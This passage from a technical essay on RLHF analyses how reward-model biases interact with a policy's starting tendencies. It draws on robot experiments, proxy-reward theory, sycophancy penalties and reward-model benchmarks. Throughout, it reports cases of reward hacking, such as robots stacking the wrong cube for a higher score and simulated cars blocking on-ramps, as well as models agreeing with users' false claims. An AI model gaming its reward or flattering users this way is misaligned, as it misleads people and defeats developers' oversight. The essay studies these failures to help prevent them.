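The best test of the rule so far in actual reinforcement learning comes from robotics. *CriticHack* (Luo, Xu and colleagues, 2026) trained robot policies on reward models that score camera images of each attempt. In one task, the robot had to open the middle drawer of a cabinet. The starting policy succeeded 17% of the time, opened the upper drawer instead 14% of the time, and otherwise mostly achieved little.

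The reward model Robometer gave successes a mean score of 0.64 and wrong-drawer attempts 0.61, so on average it ranked them correctly. But both scores were well above the mean over all attempts, 0.32. By the covariance rule, both outcomes should become more common at the expense of the low-scoring failures, and they did, with successes rising by 10.2 points and wrong-drawer attempts by 10.9. When the researchers instead trained on the simulator's record of task completion, successes rose by 13.9 points and wrong-drawer attempts by 1.6, and the latter rise could be due to chance.

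Harm can depend on the starting policy. If Robometer's mean scores for each outcome stayed the same, but the starting policy succeeded 95% of the time and split its failures evenly, the overall mean would be about 0.63. Wrong-drawer attempts would score below that mean, so weak optimization would make them rarer.

In a second task, the robot had to stack a red cube, with a similar cube nearby as a decoy. The starting policy chose a cube by its position, so training mostly shifted its choice between the two positions. Luo and colleagues therefore compared the score for stacking the wrong cube with the score for stacking the right one, rather than with the average of all attempts. The table gives five of their nine comparisons. In the "re-rendered" versions, the reward model saw images with the objects not named in the instruction put back in their original places, which removed the credit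 for moving the wrong cube.

| Task and reward | Mean score, wrong object | Mean score of what it competes with | Prediction | Wrong-object rate, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drawer, Robometer | 0.61 | 0.32 | rise | 14% → 25% |
| Drawer, RoboReward-8B | 0.95 | 0.79 | rise | 14% → 26% |
| Drawer, re-rendered Robometer | 0.19 | 0.27 | no rise | 14% → 16% |
| Stacking, Robometer | 0.67 | 0.55 | rise | 20% → 69% |
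| Stacking, re-rendered Robometer | 0.01 | 0.55 | no rise | 20% → 0% |

The prediction held in all nine cases, and the researchers made it before training in seven of them. The 2-point rise in the third row matched the rise under the true completion signal. When the two cubes were swapped, Robometer training eliminated wrong-cube stacks instead of increasing them. The reward model was the same, and the policy still chose by position, but the position that Robometer scored higher now held the correct cube.

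The stacking task also shows a difficulty with the rule. The ideal formula allows probability to move between any two outcomes, but a real policy may only be able to shift it between some of them. Someone has to work out which ones before making the comparison. That was easy for a robot choosing between two cubes, but it could be much harder for a language model.

### Habits shared across prompts

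The theorem treats each prompt separately, but a network uses the same parameters for every prompt, so an update on one changes its answers to others. Li, Pandey and Chen (2026), in *Wrong the Same Way*, studied this with a network small enough that they could calculate every probability exactly. They trained the network, which had about 100,000 parameters, on 64 multiplication questions, using an automatic checker that accepted the correct answer and one particular wrong answer to each question.

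Both accepted answers earned the same reward, so under the ideal formula the ratio between them should never change. Before training, wrong answers made up 12.8% of the accepted probability. When each question had a different accepted wrong answer, training reduced this share to 2.5%. When all 64 questions had the same one, the share ended at an average of 16.0% across ten runs, ranging from 2% to 56%. At the next larger learning rate, the share rose by 60 percentage points. When Li and colleagues gave each question its own copy of the network, the number of questions sharing a wrong answer made no difference.

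Their explanation involves another covariance. Under plain gradient training, the change in an answer's log-probability is an average of covariances over all the prompts. For each prompt, the covariance is between the reward for an answer to that prompt and how similarly that answer and the original one depend on the network's parameters. Training on questions where the checker accepts the wrong answer tends to make that answer more likely on every question, and training on questions where the checker rejects it tends to make it less likely. A question's effect is stronger the more often the model gives the wrong answer to it.

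The relevant default tendency is therefore partly the policy's habit across *all* the training prompts. If this carries over to language models, a broad reward bias, such as one towards agreement, could grow more than the per-prompt formula predicts, while a quirk limited to a few prompts could fade. It is far from certain to carry over, because the network was tiny and the shared error was the same two-digit number rather than a style or an attitude.

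Li and colleagues also compared two repairs to a checker that accepted both a shared wrong answer and scattered ones. Each repair removed the same number of errors, so counting the checker's errors would not have shown which was better. After training, accuracy was 98.7% with the shared error removed and 90.9% with the scattered ones removed. At a larger learning rate, the difference was 38 percentage points.

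### Defining a good proxy relative to a policy

The covariance theorem applies to one behaviour at a time, so a developer has to know which behaviour to look for. Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, instead judge the whole reward, also relative to a policy. They call a reward a proxy if it has a positive correlation ρ with the true reward over the behaviour of a chosen base policy, which in RLHF is the starting policy. Reward hacking occurs when a policy optimized for the proxy earns less true reward than the base policy.

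In one example, a few self-driving cars share the road with human drivers in a traffic simulator. The true goal is to shorten commutes, and the proxy is average speed. The two are correlated when everyone drives as people normally do. But a policy trained on average speed learns to block the on-ramps, so highway traffic flows freely while the cars on the ramps never move. Human drivers hardly ever do this, so it has almost no effect on the correlation under normal driving.

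Laidlaw and colleagues prove a lower bound on the change in true reward. It depends on the χ² divergence, another measure of the distance between two policies. To compute it, divide each answer's new probability by its starting probability, subtract one, square the result and average over the starting policy's answers. If training raises the proxy by G standard deviations, the true reward is certain to rise as long as

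χ² < G² / (1 − ρ²)

For a gain of one standard deviation, the limit is about 1.3 when the correlation is 0.5, 2.8 when it is 0.8 and 50 when it is 0.99. With a better proxy, the policy can move further before the guarantee stops holding.

The χ² divergence is far more sensitive than KL to answers that the starting policy rarely gives. Raising an answer's probability from 1% to 50% produces a KL divergence of 1.6 and a χ² divergence of 24. If the answer starts at one in a million, the divergences are 6.2 and about 250,000. Laidlaw and colleagues therefore recommend a χ² penalty, which keeps the policy closer to the behaviour where the correlation was good.

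An RLHF experiment tested this, using a large reward model as the true reward and a smaller one as the proxy. The starting policy scored 16.37. Training without a penalty lowered this to 9.16, the best KL penalty raised it to 16.81, and the best χ² penalty raised it to 16.94. Having some penalty made a large difference, but the advantage of χ² over KL was smaller than the variation between runs with the KL penalty.

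A correlation with the true reward provides no information about behaviour that the base policy never shows. Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, make this explicit by training a policy against the worst reward function that still has the required correlation. That function can assign arbitrarily low reward to such behaviour. In several simulated environments, their policies had better worst-case results than policies trained with Laidlaw and colleagues' method.

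A reward model can also do well on average but misjudge some behaviours that the base policy does show. Over all the robot's attempts, Robometer ranked a success above a failure 85% of the time, but it ranked a success above a wrong-drawer attempt only 54% of the time. Luo and colleagues relate this to *The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions* (Fluri et al., 2025), which shows that a reward model with low prediction error can still lead to high regret, meaning that the trained policy falls far short of the best one available. Dandapanthula and colleagues' one-in-a-million bad answer is an example of low error with high regret.

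### Whether the measurement has to be repeated during training

The covariance changes along with the policy, so a gap measured at the start can go out of date. *EvoRS* (2026) argues that developers need to judge a reward on the answers the policy produces during optimization, not only on a fixed test set. This would make the second view laborious to apply, because someone would have to keep labelling new answers throughout training.

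Sometimes a measurement made in advance is enough for developers to trust a reward without knowing anything about the policy's habits, as the first view recommends. *Calibrated Decision Rewards* (2026) used answers from four language models to adjust a language model judge so that its scores matched the probability that an answer was correct. It then froze the judge and used it to train a fifth model, Qwen3-1.7B. Across the 25,600 samples in each run, which were checked against an answer key, the average reward never exceeded the policy's true accuracy, and the gap between them stayed flat throughout training. But this was a small policy answering questions with known answers, where a well-calibrated judge leaves little for training to exploit.

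## The view that opposite biases correct each other

If a policy hedges too often and its reward model underrates hedged answers, training may leave the policy hedging about as often as it should. On this view, developers should judge a reward bias by where it takes a particular policy. A complementary bias is useful even though it makes the scores less accurate.

### The reward that produces a chosen distribution

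Suppose developers know exactly what distribution of answers they want for a prompt, and call it p*. Ideal training with a KL penalty gives each answer the probability π₀(y) · exp(βr(y)) / Z. Setting this equal to p*(y) and solving for the reward gives

r(y) = (1/β) · log(p*(y) / π₀(y)) + c

where c can be any constant. The ideal reward is high for answers that the starting policy gives too rarely and low for answers that it gives too often. An excellent answer that the policy already gives often enough earns no bonus.

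Balasubramanian and Kasiviswanathan (2026), in *A Quantitative Characterization of Forgetting in Post-Training*, use this formula to study how models lose old skills while learning new ones. Their target is a mixture of an old behaviour and a new one. Their starting policy has both, but in the wrong proportions. They call the reward a "log-density correction" and show that training on it recovers the target mixture exactly.

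The formula implies that accurate scores can be the wrong reward to train on. *Reward Shaping for (Inference-Time) Alignment* (2026) uses the example of a political question that the starting policy answers with a left-leaning response 90% of the time and a neutral one 10% of the time, though the user prefers the neutral one. If the neutral answer is truly one point better, training on the true reward at β = 1 raises its share only to 23%. Reaching 50% requires a gap of log 9, or 2.2 points, so the reward model has to overstate the neutral answer's advantage by 1.2 points.

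Developers could instead keep the accurate scores and raise the pressure to 2.2, which would have the same effect on this question. But that would also multiply the effect of every other difference in the scores, including those caused by the reward model's other errors, whereas a targeted exaggeration changes only one behaviour.

In practice, nobody knows p* for whole answers. If developers did, they could sample from it directly instead of training a policy. But they may have a view about how often a model should hedge, agree or write at length, so the usable version of the formula is the one for a single behaviour.

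### How much bias a given default needs

Suppose people want a hedge, such as "I think" or "I'm not certain", in half of the answers to some kind of question. The reward model underrates hedged answers, and at β = 1 this multiplies the odds of a hedge by ¼. A policy that hedges 80% of the time starts with odds of 4 to 1, so training brings it to the target of even odds. A policy that hedges 20% of the time falls to 6%, which is further from the target than if the reward model had scored hedged and unhedged answers equally and left it at 20%.

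The odds rule gives the general condition. Write logit(p) for the log-odds, log(p / (1 − p)). Training adds βd to the log-odds of the behaviour, where d is the reward gap, so the correction is exact when

βd = logit(target) − logit(default)

For a default of 80% and a target of 50%, the right-hand side is log ¼, or about −1.39. For a default of 20% and the same target, it is about +1.39, so that policy needs a bias of the same size in favour of hedging. The table shows how the original bias affects four policies as the pressure rises.

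| Default share of hedged answers | βd needed to reach 50% | Share at β = 1 | Share at β = 2 | Share at β = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | −2.94 | 83% | 54% | 23% |
| 80% | −1.39 | 50% | 20% | 6% |
| 50% | 0 | 20% | 6% | 1.5% |
| 20% | +1.39 | 6% | 1.5% | 0.4% |

At twice the right pressure, the 80% policy overshoots to 20%, as far below the target as it started above it. Any higher pressure leaves it farther from the target than no training would. A bias brings a policy closer to its target only if it pushes in the right direction and by less than twice the policy's starting distance from the target, measured in log-odds.

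As with any behaviour, log(m₁/m₀) takes the place of βd if the scores of hedged and unhedged answers differ in spread.

Most of the reward models that Fein and colleagues tested gave lower scores to correct answers that hedged. If opposite biases correct each other, this penalty does harm when training a policy that hedges too little, but might help when training one that hedges too much. Their tests can't show which case is more common.

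### Biases that favour what the policy already does

A reward bias can also grow out of the default itself. Suppose the reward model adds a bonus for answers that the starting policy finds probable:

r(y) = V(y) + α · log π₀(y)

Here V is the true reward and α is the strength of the bonus. Since exp(αβ · log π₀(y)) is π₀(y) raised to the power αβ, the trained policy is proportional to

π₀(y)^(1 + αβ) · exp(βV(y))

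When two answers are equally good, only the first factor distinguishes them. If the starting policy splits them 70/30 and αβ = 1, training squares the ratio, making the split about 84/16. At αβ = 2 it becomes about 93/7. A bonus for improbable answers has the opposite effect. At αβ = −1 the exponent is zero, so the split becomes 50/50, while at αβ = −2 the correction overshoots and the split becomes 30/70.

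Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, argue that a positive α comes from human raters. They call this typicality bias and link it to findings in psychology that people like familiar things and tend to trust text that is easy to read. To test for it, they took 6,874 pairs of answers from HelpSteer, a dataset in which raters score correctness and overall helpfulness separately. The two answers in each pair had the same correctness score. Answers to which a base model assigned higher probability tended to get higher helpfulness scores. They estimated α at 0.57 ± 0.07 using Llama 3.1 405B and 0.65 ± 0.07 using GLM 4.5.

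Answers matched on correctness still differ in other ways, so some of the preference for probable text may be a preference for clear writing, which is a merit. Zhang and colleagues also fitted α to log-probability per token, whereas the formula uses the log-probability of the whole answer. For answers of 100 tokens, an α of 0.57 per token is about 0.006 for the whole answer. If reward scores and helpfulness ratings had the same scale, the exponent at β = 1 would be 1.006, and squaring the ratios would take a pressure of about 175. Some developers use KL penalties light enough to reach that pressure. At a KL weight of 0.001, which is a pressure of 1,000, the exponent would be 6.7.

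This sharpening is harmful only where people want variety. When a question has one correct answer and the policy already favours it, a typicality bonus makes the policy more reliable. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) finds that a model's answers can be more or less varied than the target, depending on the model and the dataset. For a model whose answers are too varied, typicality bias would be complementary because it would reduce that variety.

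Zhang and colleagues leave the reward unchanged and instead ask a trained model to write several answers with a probability for each, then sample from that list. In creative writing, this made the output 1.6 to 2.1 times as diverse as direct requests did. When asked directly for a US state, models kept naming a few, such as California and Texas. When Claude 4 Sonnet was asked for a distribution over the states, its answer was close to their frequencies in a large collection of web text, with a KL divergence of 0.12. Much of the starting policy's variety therefore survives training and can be recovered, though these results don't establish that typicality bias hid it.

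### Removing the starting policy from the result

Even with α = 0, the trained model keeps some of the starting policy's habits. Xiao, Li and colleagues (2024), in *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF*, regard this as a fault of the KL penalty. They think that on questions of taste or opinion, a model should give each answer as often as people prefer it. If 70% of people prefer one of two answers, the model should give that answer 70% of the time. At β = 1, training with a reward model that has learned those preferences perfectly multiplies the starting policy's odds of giving that answer by 70/30, so the trained policy matches people's preferences only if it started at 50/50.

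When the starting policy strongly favors one answer, the answer most people prefer can remain rare after training. If the policy gives one answer 99% of the time and 70% of people prefer the other, training at β = 1 raises the preferred answer's share from 1% to only 2.3%. Minority views fare even worse when the starting policy disfavors them. Xiao and colleagues call the extreme case preference collapse, in which minority preferences have almost no effect on the model's output. They prove that replacing KL with another f-divergence does not remove the problem.

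They also looked for lopsided defaults in a real model, Llama-2-7B, by sampling two answers to each prompt and comparing their probabilities. One answer was very often far more probable than the other, while the reward model's preferences between the same answers were more even. They suspect that differences in length cause this, since every extra token multiplies an answer's probability by a number below one. If so, the comparison overstates how one-sided the model's opinions are. A long answer in favour of tea may be far less probable than a short one in favour of coffee, even if the model recommends tea half the time across all wordings.

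They propose replacing the KL penalty with a reward for entropy, a measure of how spread out the policy's answers are. They find that subtracting log π(y) from the reward is essentially the only penalty that makes the trained policy proportional to exp(r) alone. This "preference matching" regularizer is the same as the αβ = −1 case above. The KL penalty at β = 1 subtracts log π(y) and adds log π₀(y), and a reward bonus of −log π₀(y) cancels the second term.

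With complete cancellation, OPT-1.3B, a small language model, stopped producing readable text. Its perplexity, roughly the number of tokens the model is choosing among at each step, was 2,343, compared with about 7 after ordinary RLHF. The damage to Llama-2-7B was milder, with a perplexity of 7.15 compared with 5.48. Xiao and colleagues argue that nearly all possible strings of tokens are meaningless, that a reward model may not score these strings reliably, and that the starting policy had kept them out of the output.

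This result supports a rival reading of the starting policy. *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (Korbak, Perez and Buckley, 2022) treats it as a prior, meaning what one believes before seeing the evidence. The factor exp(βr) is the evidence, and the trained policy is the posterior, the belief after combining the two. *Agentic Monte Carlo* (2026) gives a short proof of the equivalence. On this reading, the KL penalty is meant to preserve what the model learned from its original training data. Korbak and colleagues point out that always giving the highest-scoring answer, the optimum without a penalty, would be undesirable even if the reward captured human preferences perfectly.

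The two readings use the same equation but disagree about whether training should preserve a 70/30 split between equally rewarded answers. If the starting policy is a prior, training should preserve the split because the evidence favours neither answer, but if the default is an error, training should remove it. The right reading depends on what the default reflects. A policy's preference for grammatical sentences contains much information that the reward model lacks. Its preference for California over Vermont mostly reflects how often people write about each state, which nobody chose as a target.

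A training method can treat the starting policy as a prior in some respects and correct it in others. Xiao and colleagues' revised method uses the entropy reward for answers that are reasonably probable under the starting policy and keeps the KL penalty for the rest. On Llama-2-7B at β = 1, with a mid-range threshold, this reduced the mismatch with the reward model's preferences (measured as a KL divergence) from 2.23 to 1.57, while perplexity rose only from 4.82 to 5.64. But correcting the mismatch also lengthened the average answer from 108 tokens to 254, close to the highest average for any of their models.

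GX-Chen and colleagues' method in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, called MARA, limits the correction by quality instead. It takes a good answer z that the starting policy gives often and raises the reward of other good answers until they are equally probable under the ideal policy. For a good answer y, the odds rule requires a new reward of

r(z) + (1/β) · log(π₀(z) / π₀(y))

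If z is a hundred times as common as y, the bonus is 4.6 points at β = 1 and 0.46 at β = 10. Bad answers get no bonus, so the policy stays close to where it started where there are no good answers. The researchers report more diverse output with no loss of quality, from language models and from a model that designs molecules. This is good evidence that a deliberate bias against a policy's tendencies can correct them, but weaker evidence about the biases that reward models pick up by accident. MARA calculates each bonus from the policy's own probabilities, whereas there is no reason to expect a rater's prejudice to be the right size.

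### A penalty that stops a behaviour from growing

Shapira and colleagues derive a deliberate bias against sycophancy. Their aim is modest: training should not make the model agree with false claims more often than it did before. Among all the policies that meet this condition, they look for the one closest in KL divergence to the policy that ordinary RLHF would produce, so as to keep the other benefits of training. They prove that there is exactly one, and that developers can reach it by subtracting a fixed penalty from the reward of every answer that agrees with the false claim:

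λ* = max(0, (1/β) · log(m₁/m₀))

Here m₁ and m₀ are the averages of exp(βr) over agreeing and correcting answers, respectively. By the odds rule, training multiplies the odds of agreement by m₁/m₀, and a penalty of λ multiplies them by exp(−βλ), so the two effects cancel when λ = λ*. If training would reduce agreement without a penalty, the penalty is zero. Every agreeing answer loses the same amount of reward, so training still favours better-written answers within each group.

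Suppose a policy agrees with a false claim 20% of the time, and the reward model multiplies the odds of agreement by 4 at β = 1. Training without a correction raises the rate to 50%. A penalty of 1.39 on agreement keeps it at 20%, but that original rate may be far from the right one. A policy that endorsed half of its users' false claims before training would still endorse half afterwards.

Correcting the default takes a larger penalty. For a target below the default, the extra amount is

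(1/β) · (logit(default) − logit(target))

Bringing the example policy down to 5% takes another 1.56 points, for a total of 2.94. The minimal penalty cancels the reward model's bias. The extra 1.56 points are a complementary bias in the full sense, because they would be needed even if the reward model had no bias.

Calculating a separate penalty for each prompt would take a lot of computation and might not carry over to new prompts, so Shapira and colleagues also describe a single penalty for all prompts with false claims. This holds the *average* rate of agreement at its default, but the rate on individual prompts can still change. Suppose the policy agrees 20% of the time on each of two prompts, and the reward model multiplies the odds of agreement by 4 on the first and has no bias on the second. At β = 1, the shared penalty that keeps the average at 20% is 0.84. Agreement rises to 30% on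 the first prompt and falls to 10% on the second.

Either penalty needs a detector that recognizes agreement with a false claim during training. People often imply their beliefs without stating them, and a neutral reply can be hard to tell from a soft endorsement, so Shapira and colleagues expect any detector to make systematic mistakes that the policy could learn to exploit. They did not test their penalty, but they support the general approach by citing Papadatos and Freedman's experiments, in which subtracting a measure of agreement from the reward lowered sycophancy under best-of-N sampling. It is still unknown whether the minimal penalty preserves more of the benefits of RLHF than a cruder one.

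### What happens when the policy, prompts or pressure change

The main objection to relying on opposite biases is that they cancel only under particular conditions. Exact correction depends on the pressure, the reward gap, the default and the target, and developers often change the first three without meaning to disturb the balance.

Pressure is the easiest to change by accident. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) points out that multiplying every score by a constant has the same effect as multiplying the pressure by that constant. Two reward models can therefore rank all answers identically, and so do equally well on any test of ranking accuracy, but still train different policies. If one has twice the scale of the other, it takes the policy that hedges 80% of the time to 20% instead of 50%. A developer who adds an offset by hand can divide it by β to keep the product constant, but a bias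 that the reward model learned from raters scales with the rest of the score. *Reward Bias Substitution* also warns that a fix aimed at one feature may overcorrect it or move the pressure to a correlated feature.

Without a KL penalty, no fixed offset gives an exact correction. As β grows without limit, any constant penalty on hedging drives the ideal share of hedged answers to zero, and any constant bonus drives it to 100%. A training run can then end on the target only if it stops at the right moment.

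Another difficulty is that a default of 80% may be an average of very different rates across prompts. If a policy hedges on 95% of medical questions and 65% of historical ones, multiplying the odds of hedging by ¼ lowers those rates to 83% and 32%. The average of 57% is fairly close to the target of 50%, but the policy still hedges far too much on medical questions and now hedges too little on historical ones.

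The target rate may also differ between kinds of question. Suppose a model ought to hedge on 10% of easy questions and 90% of hard ones, but hedges on 80% of both. A constant penalty that multiplies the odds of hedging by ¼ brings both rates to 50%. If there are equally many easy and hard questions, the overall rate is now exactly right, but the rate on hard questions has moved further from its target. A constant offset multiplies the odds by the same factor everywhere, so it can't teach a policy to tell easy questions from hard ones. That takes a more accurate reward, one that depends on whether a hedge is warranted. This is a strong reason to prefer repairing the scores when the policy misjudges where a behaviour is warranted. Opposite biases are better suited to correcting how often the behaviour occurs overall.

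A new policy can change both sides of the formula. Its default hedging rate may differ, as with the policy that starts at 20% and falls to 6%. The reward gap may also differ, since a new policy may phrase its hedges differently. *Generalisation of RLHF under Reward Shift and Clipped KL Regularisation* (2026) similarly distinguishes the prompts and answers on which a reward model is trained from those it scores once the policy has changed. A reward model with low error on the first set may still have high error on the second.

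One reply is that developers can measure the default and the gap again for each new policy, but this measurement is least reliable for the most extreme defaults, which also need the largest corrections. If the true default is 80%, 400 sampled answers are enough to estimate the log-odds with a standard error of about 0.125, which would put the final share off by about 3 percentage points. If the true default is 99%, only about four of the 400 answers lack the behaviour, so the standard error is about 0.5 and the final share could easily be off by 12 points.

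Another reply is to build the policy's own probabilities into the reward. MARA uses the starting policy's probabilities and includes β, which sets the optimization pressure, so its bonuses adjust automatically when developers change the policy, the prompts or the pressure. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses the policy's *current* probabilities instead. Its method divides the reward for each outcome by how often the policy now produces that outcome, which lowers the reward for common outcomes. The policy stops changing when the adjusted rewards are all equal, which happens when each outcome's share is proportional to its original reward.

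To get hedges in 20% of answers, a developer could set the original rewards at 0.2 for a hedged answer and 0.8 for an unhedged one, then divide each by the policy's probability of giving that kind of answer. A policy that hedges 80% of the time then receives 0.25 for a hedged answer and 4 for an unhedged one, so hedging falls. A policy that hedges 5% of the time receives 4 and 0.84, so hedging rises. The same rule corrects both policies, and it has a stable target even without a KL penalty. Adding the penalty puts the result between the target and the starting policy. The method needs a reliable count of how often each outcome occurs, and dividing by the probability of a very rare outcome produces huge rewards that could make training unstable.

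## The view that a reward model and its policy should share an origin

A reward model's bias can change unexpectedly when the policy changes. On the shared-origin view, developers should avoid this by building the reward model from the same model as the policy and training it on the kind of text it will score.

A reward model can match a policy in its starting weights (the numbers that training adjusts), its data or its preferences. Their data match if the reward model learns from the kinds of prompts and answers that occur in the policy's training. Their preferences match if both favour the same traits, such as long answers. The case for a shared origin concerns weights and data, whereas a complementary bias is a deliberate mismatch in preferences. The third and fourth views therefore conflict only if sharing weights or data also makes the preferences more alike.

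### Why errors can grow outside the training data

A reward model's mean error on the policy's answers can be written as an average over its own training data. Each error in that average is multiplied by a ratio: how often the policy produces the answer, divided by how often it occurs in the training data. Applying the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality to this average, *Generalisation of RLHF under Reward Shift and Clipped KL Regularisation* derives the bound

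mean error on the policy's answers ≤ C × root-mean-square error on the training data

where C = √(1 + χ²), and χ² measures how far the policy's prompts and answers are from the reward model's training data. If one kind of answer makes up 1% of the training data but half of the policy's output, C is about 5. A root-mean-square error of 0.05 could then become a mean error of 0.25. C is at most the product of a factor for prompts and a factor for answers, so mismatches of that size in both would allow an error 25 times as large. This is only an upper limit, and a reward model may do well on text unlike anything in its training data.

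A good match at the start also weakens as training proceeds. Ideal training reweights answers by exp(βr), so errors on high-scoring answers come to matter most. *How Neural Reward Models Learn Features for Policy Optimization* (2026) describes this as a prediction problem with exponential weights. If the reward model was trained on the starting policy's answers, and their scores follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1, then C is exp(β²/2), which is 1.6 at β = 1, 7.4 at β = 2 and 90 at β = 3.

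More comparisons from the starting policy may not solve this. In *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025) point out that a reward model usually can't represent people's preferences exactly, so training makes it most accurate where the comparisons are most common. In their example, a policy picks points on a plane and the reward model has only four hidden units. Ordinary PPO first raised the true reward, then lowered it as the policy left the region where the reward model was accurate.

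### PPO and best-of-N in RewardBench 2

The most direct evidence for matching comes from *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025), which used each of 17 reward models separately to train the same policy with PPO. That policy was Tulu 3 8B SFT, a fine-tuned version of Meta's Llama 3.1 8B that had not yet been through reinforcement learning. The prompts came from the Tulu preference data, and the KL penalty had a weight of 0.05 (a pressure of 20).

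Fourteen of the reward models started from a Tulu checkpoint, either the policy's own (SFT) or a later one from the same series (RL). The other three started from Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, Meta's assistant version of the same base model. The reward models learned from the Tulu comparisons (about 270,000), the Skywork comparisons (about 80,000) or both.

The table's PPO column gives the best checkpoint's average score over nine benchmarks. The untrained policy averaged 54.1 on the same nine. The last column gives the average score over seven benchmarks when the reward model picked the best of 16 answers from the untrained policy. The two columns use different benchmarks, so scores are comparable only within a column.

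| Reward model's start | Comparisons | RewardBench 2 accuracy | After PPO | Best-of-16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tulu RL | Both | 68.7 | 59.8 | 52.4 |
| Tulu SFT | Both | 67.9 | 60.4 | 53.8 |
| Tulu RL | Both | 64.8 | 59.9 | 51.7 |
| Tulu SFT | Tulu | 60.0 | 59.5 | 53.6 |
| Tulu SFT | Tulu | 60.0 | 60.1 | 52.2 |
| Tulu SFT | Tulu | 59.9 | 59.6 | 51.2 |
| Tulu SFT | Tulu | 59.1 | 60.3 | 53.0 |
| Tulu SFT | Tulu | 55.6 | 60.7 | 51.5 |
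| Tulu SFT | Tulu | 49.8 | 60.2 | 48.0 |
| Tulu SFT | Tulu, flipped labels | 42.0 | 56.4 | 49.8 |
| Tulu SFT | Tulu, flipped labels | 21.9 | 54.2 | 39.7 |
| Tulu SFT | Tulu, flipped labels | 6.1 | 38.0 | 20.8 |
| Llama Instruct | Both | 72.9 | 54.5 | 56.4 |
| Llama Instruct | Both | 71.9 | 55.8 | 55.7 |
| Llama Instruct | Tulu | 69.4 | 56.4 | 54.7 |
| Tulu SFT | Skywork | 66.7 | 57.0 | 50.0 |
| Tulu SFT | Skywork | 65.6 | 58.5 | 49.2 |

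(Rows with the same description differ in training settings or random seed.)

The first nine reward models range from 49.8% to 68.7% in accuracy, but the policies they trained all scored between 59.5 and 60.7. Tulu 3 8B DPO, which was trained on the same preference data without a separate reward model, scored 60.3. Extra accuracy made almost no difference to PPO among decent, matched reward models. Accuracy mattered far more among the bad reward models that Malik and colleagues made by flipping preference labels, which marked the worse answer as the better one.

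The three Llama-based reward models had the highest accuracy and the best results in best-of-16, but they hardly improved the policy under PPO. The effect of the starting checkpoint is clearest among reward models trained on the same comparisons with the same settings. With both sets of comparisons, the reward model that started from Tulu SFT took the policy to 60.4, while the two that started from Llama Instruct took it to 54.5 and 55.8. In best-of-16, the two Llama Instruct models were ahead by about 2 to 3 points. Across a larger set of 113 reward models, accuracy correlated with best-of-16 performance at 0.87.

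The range of the training text can't explain this drop, because the Llama-based reward models learned from the same comparisons as the Tulu-based ones. Both also came from the same pretrained base model. They differed in the later training that turned the base model into an assistant. The reward models that started from Tulu RL did about as well as those that started from the policy's own checkpoint, so on this evidence a common post-training history is enough to avoid the drop.

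It is less clear why that history matters. The two kinds of reward model may agree on the starting policy's answers but diverge on the answers PPO moves towards. They may also differ in the scale of their scores, which would change the effective pressure, or in how much their scores vary among the policy's answers, which affects the speed of training. Any of these would harm PPO more than best-of-N, which depends only on ranks and never moves the policy. Malik and colleagues found that the gap remained at a KL weight of 0.0325, a pressure of about 31. But if the Llama-based scores were too widely spread, it would take a test at a *lower* pressure to reveal it.

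The drop for the two Skywork-only reward models is smaller and has more possible causes. Malik and colleagues attribute it to the difference between the reward model's training prompts and the PPO prompts. But the Skywork data also has different answers and labels, and less than a third as many comparisons. These two reward models also did poorly in best-of-16, so they may have been worse at judging these tasks. Adding the Tulu comparisons removed the drop.

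Malik and colleagues advise developers to apply a high-scoring reward model's training recipe to their own checkpoint instead of using the finished reward model. This advice is sensible for a setup like theirs, but the evidence comes from one 8-billion-parameter policy and five mismatched reward models. They also excluded every reward model whose tokenizer (the component that splits text into units) differed from the policy's, because PPO is complicated to run with two tokenizers.

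### Results with other policies

The pattern is much weaker in *Pre-Trained Policy Discriminators are General Reward Models* (Dou, Liu and colleagues, 2025), which used PPO to train four policies with each of five conventional reward models. The InternLM2 reward models come from the same series as the first policy. Skywork-8B is built on Llama 3.1 8B, and Skywork-27B on Google's Gemma 2. The scores are averages over 20 benchmarks.

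| Policy | Before training | InternLM2-7B | InternLM2-20B | Skywork-8B | Skywork-27B | WorldPM-72B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| InternLM3-8B | 56.5 | 57.8 | 58.1 | 57.9 | 58.3 | 60.5 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 47.4 | 48.1 | 47.7 | 49.2 | 49.4 | 49.6 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 55.0 | 55.0 | 56.2 | 57.0 | 57.8 | 58.8 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 64.5 | 64.3 | 65.3 | 66.1 | 66.6 | 67.2 |

WorldPM-72B, by far the largest reward model, was the best of the five for every policy. There may still be a family advantage, since InternLM2-7B was only 0.1 points behind Skywork-8B when training the InternLM policy but 1.2 to 2.1 points behind when training the others. That advantage of one or two points could be noise, and it is much smaller than the roughly 5-point drop in Malik and colleagues' cleanest comparison.

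Broad training data may substitute for a shared origin. Dou and colleagues' own reward model, POLAR-7B, was first trained on answers from a large pool of language models to tell whether two answers came from the same model. It started from an InternLM model, yet the Llama policy gained most from it, rising from 47.4 to 56.3. However, POLAR-7B also had an advantage over the conventional reward models because it compared each answer with a good reference answer during training.

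Similarly, the judge in *Calibrated Decision Rewards* remained reliable on a policy that had supplied none of its data, at least on questions with definite answers.

### Attempts to repair a mismatch

In *It Takes Two*, Lu, Shen and colleagues (2024) made an early attempt to measure the fit between a reward model and a policy. They trained ten reward models and ten policies of varying quality to answer questions from StackExchange, and ran RLHF on every pairing. Past a certain point, improving either model did not improve the result. Their best reward model did well on standard preference data, but disagreed with human judges 35–40% of the time when comparing answers from two of the policies. Some of those answers may have been so close in quality that people would also disagree about which was better.

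For each prompt, Lu and colleagues' measure, SEAM, takes answers that the reward model overrates, multiplies the size of each error by the policy's probability of writing that answer, and adds up the results. They found these answers by borrowing replies to similar questions, asking GPT-4 for worse replies or searching for text that fools the reward model. Removing the prompts with the worst mismatch improved RLHF performance by 4.5%, even though it left less training data. All the reward models and policies started from Llama 2 7B, so starting from the same weights hadn't prevented the mismatch.

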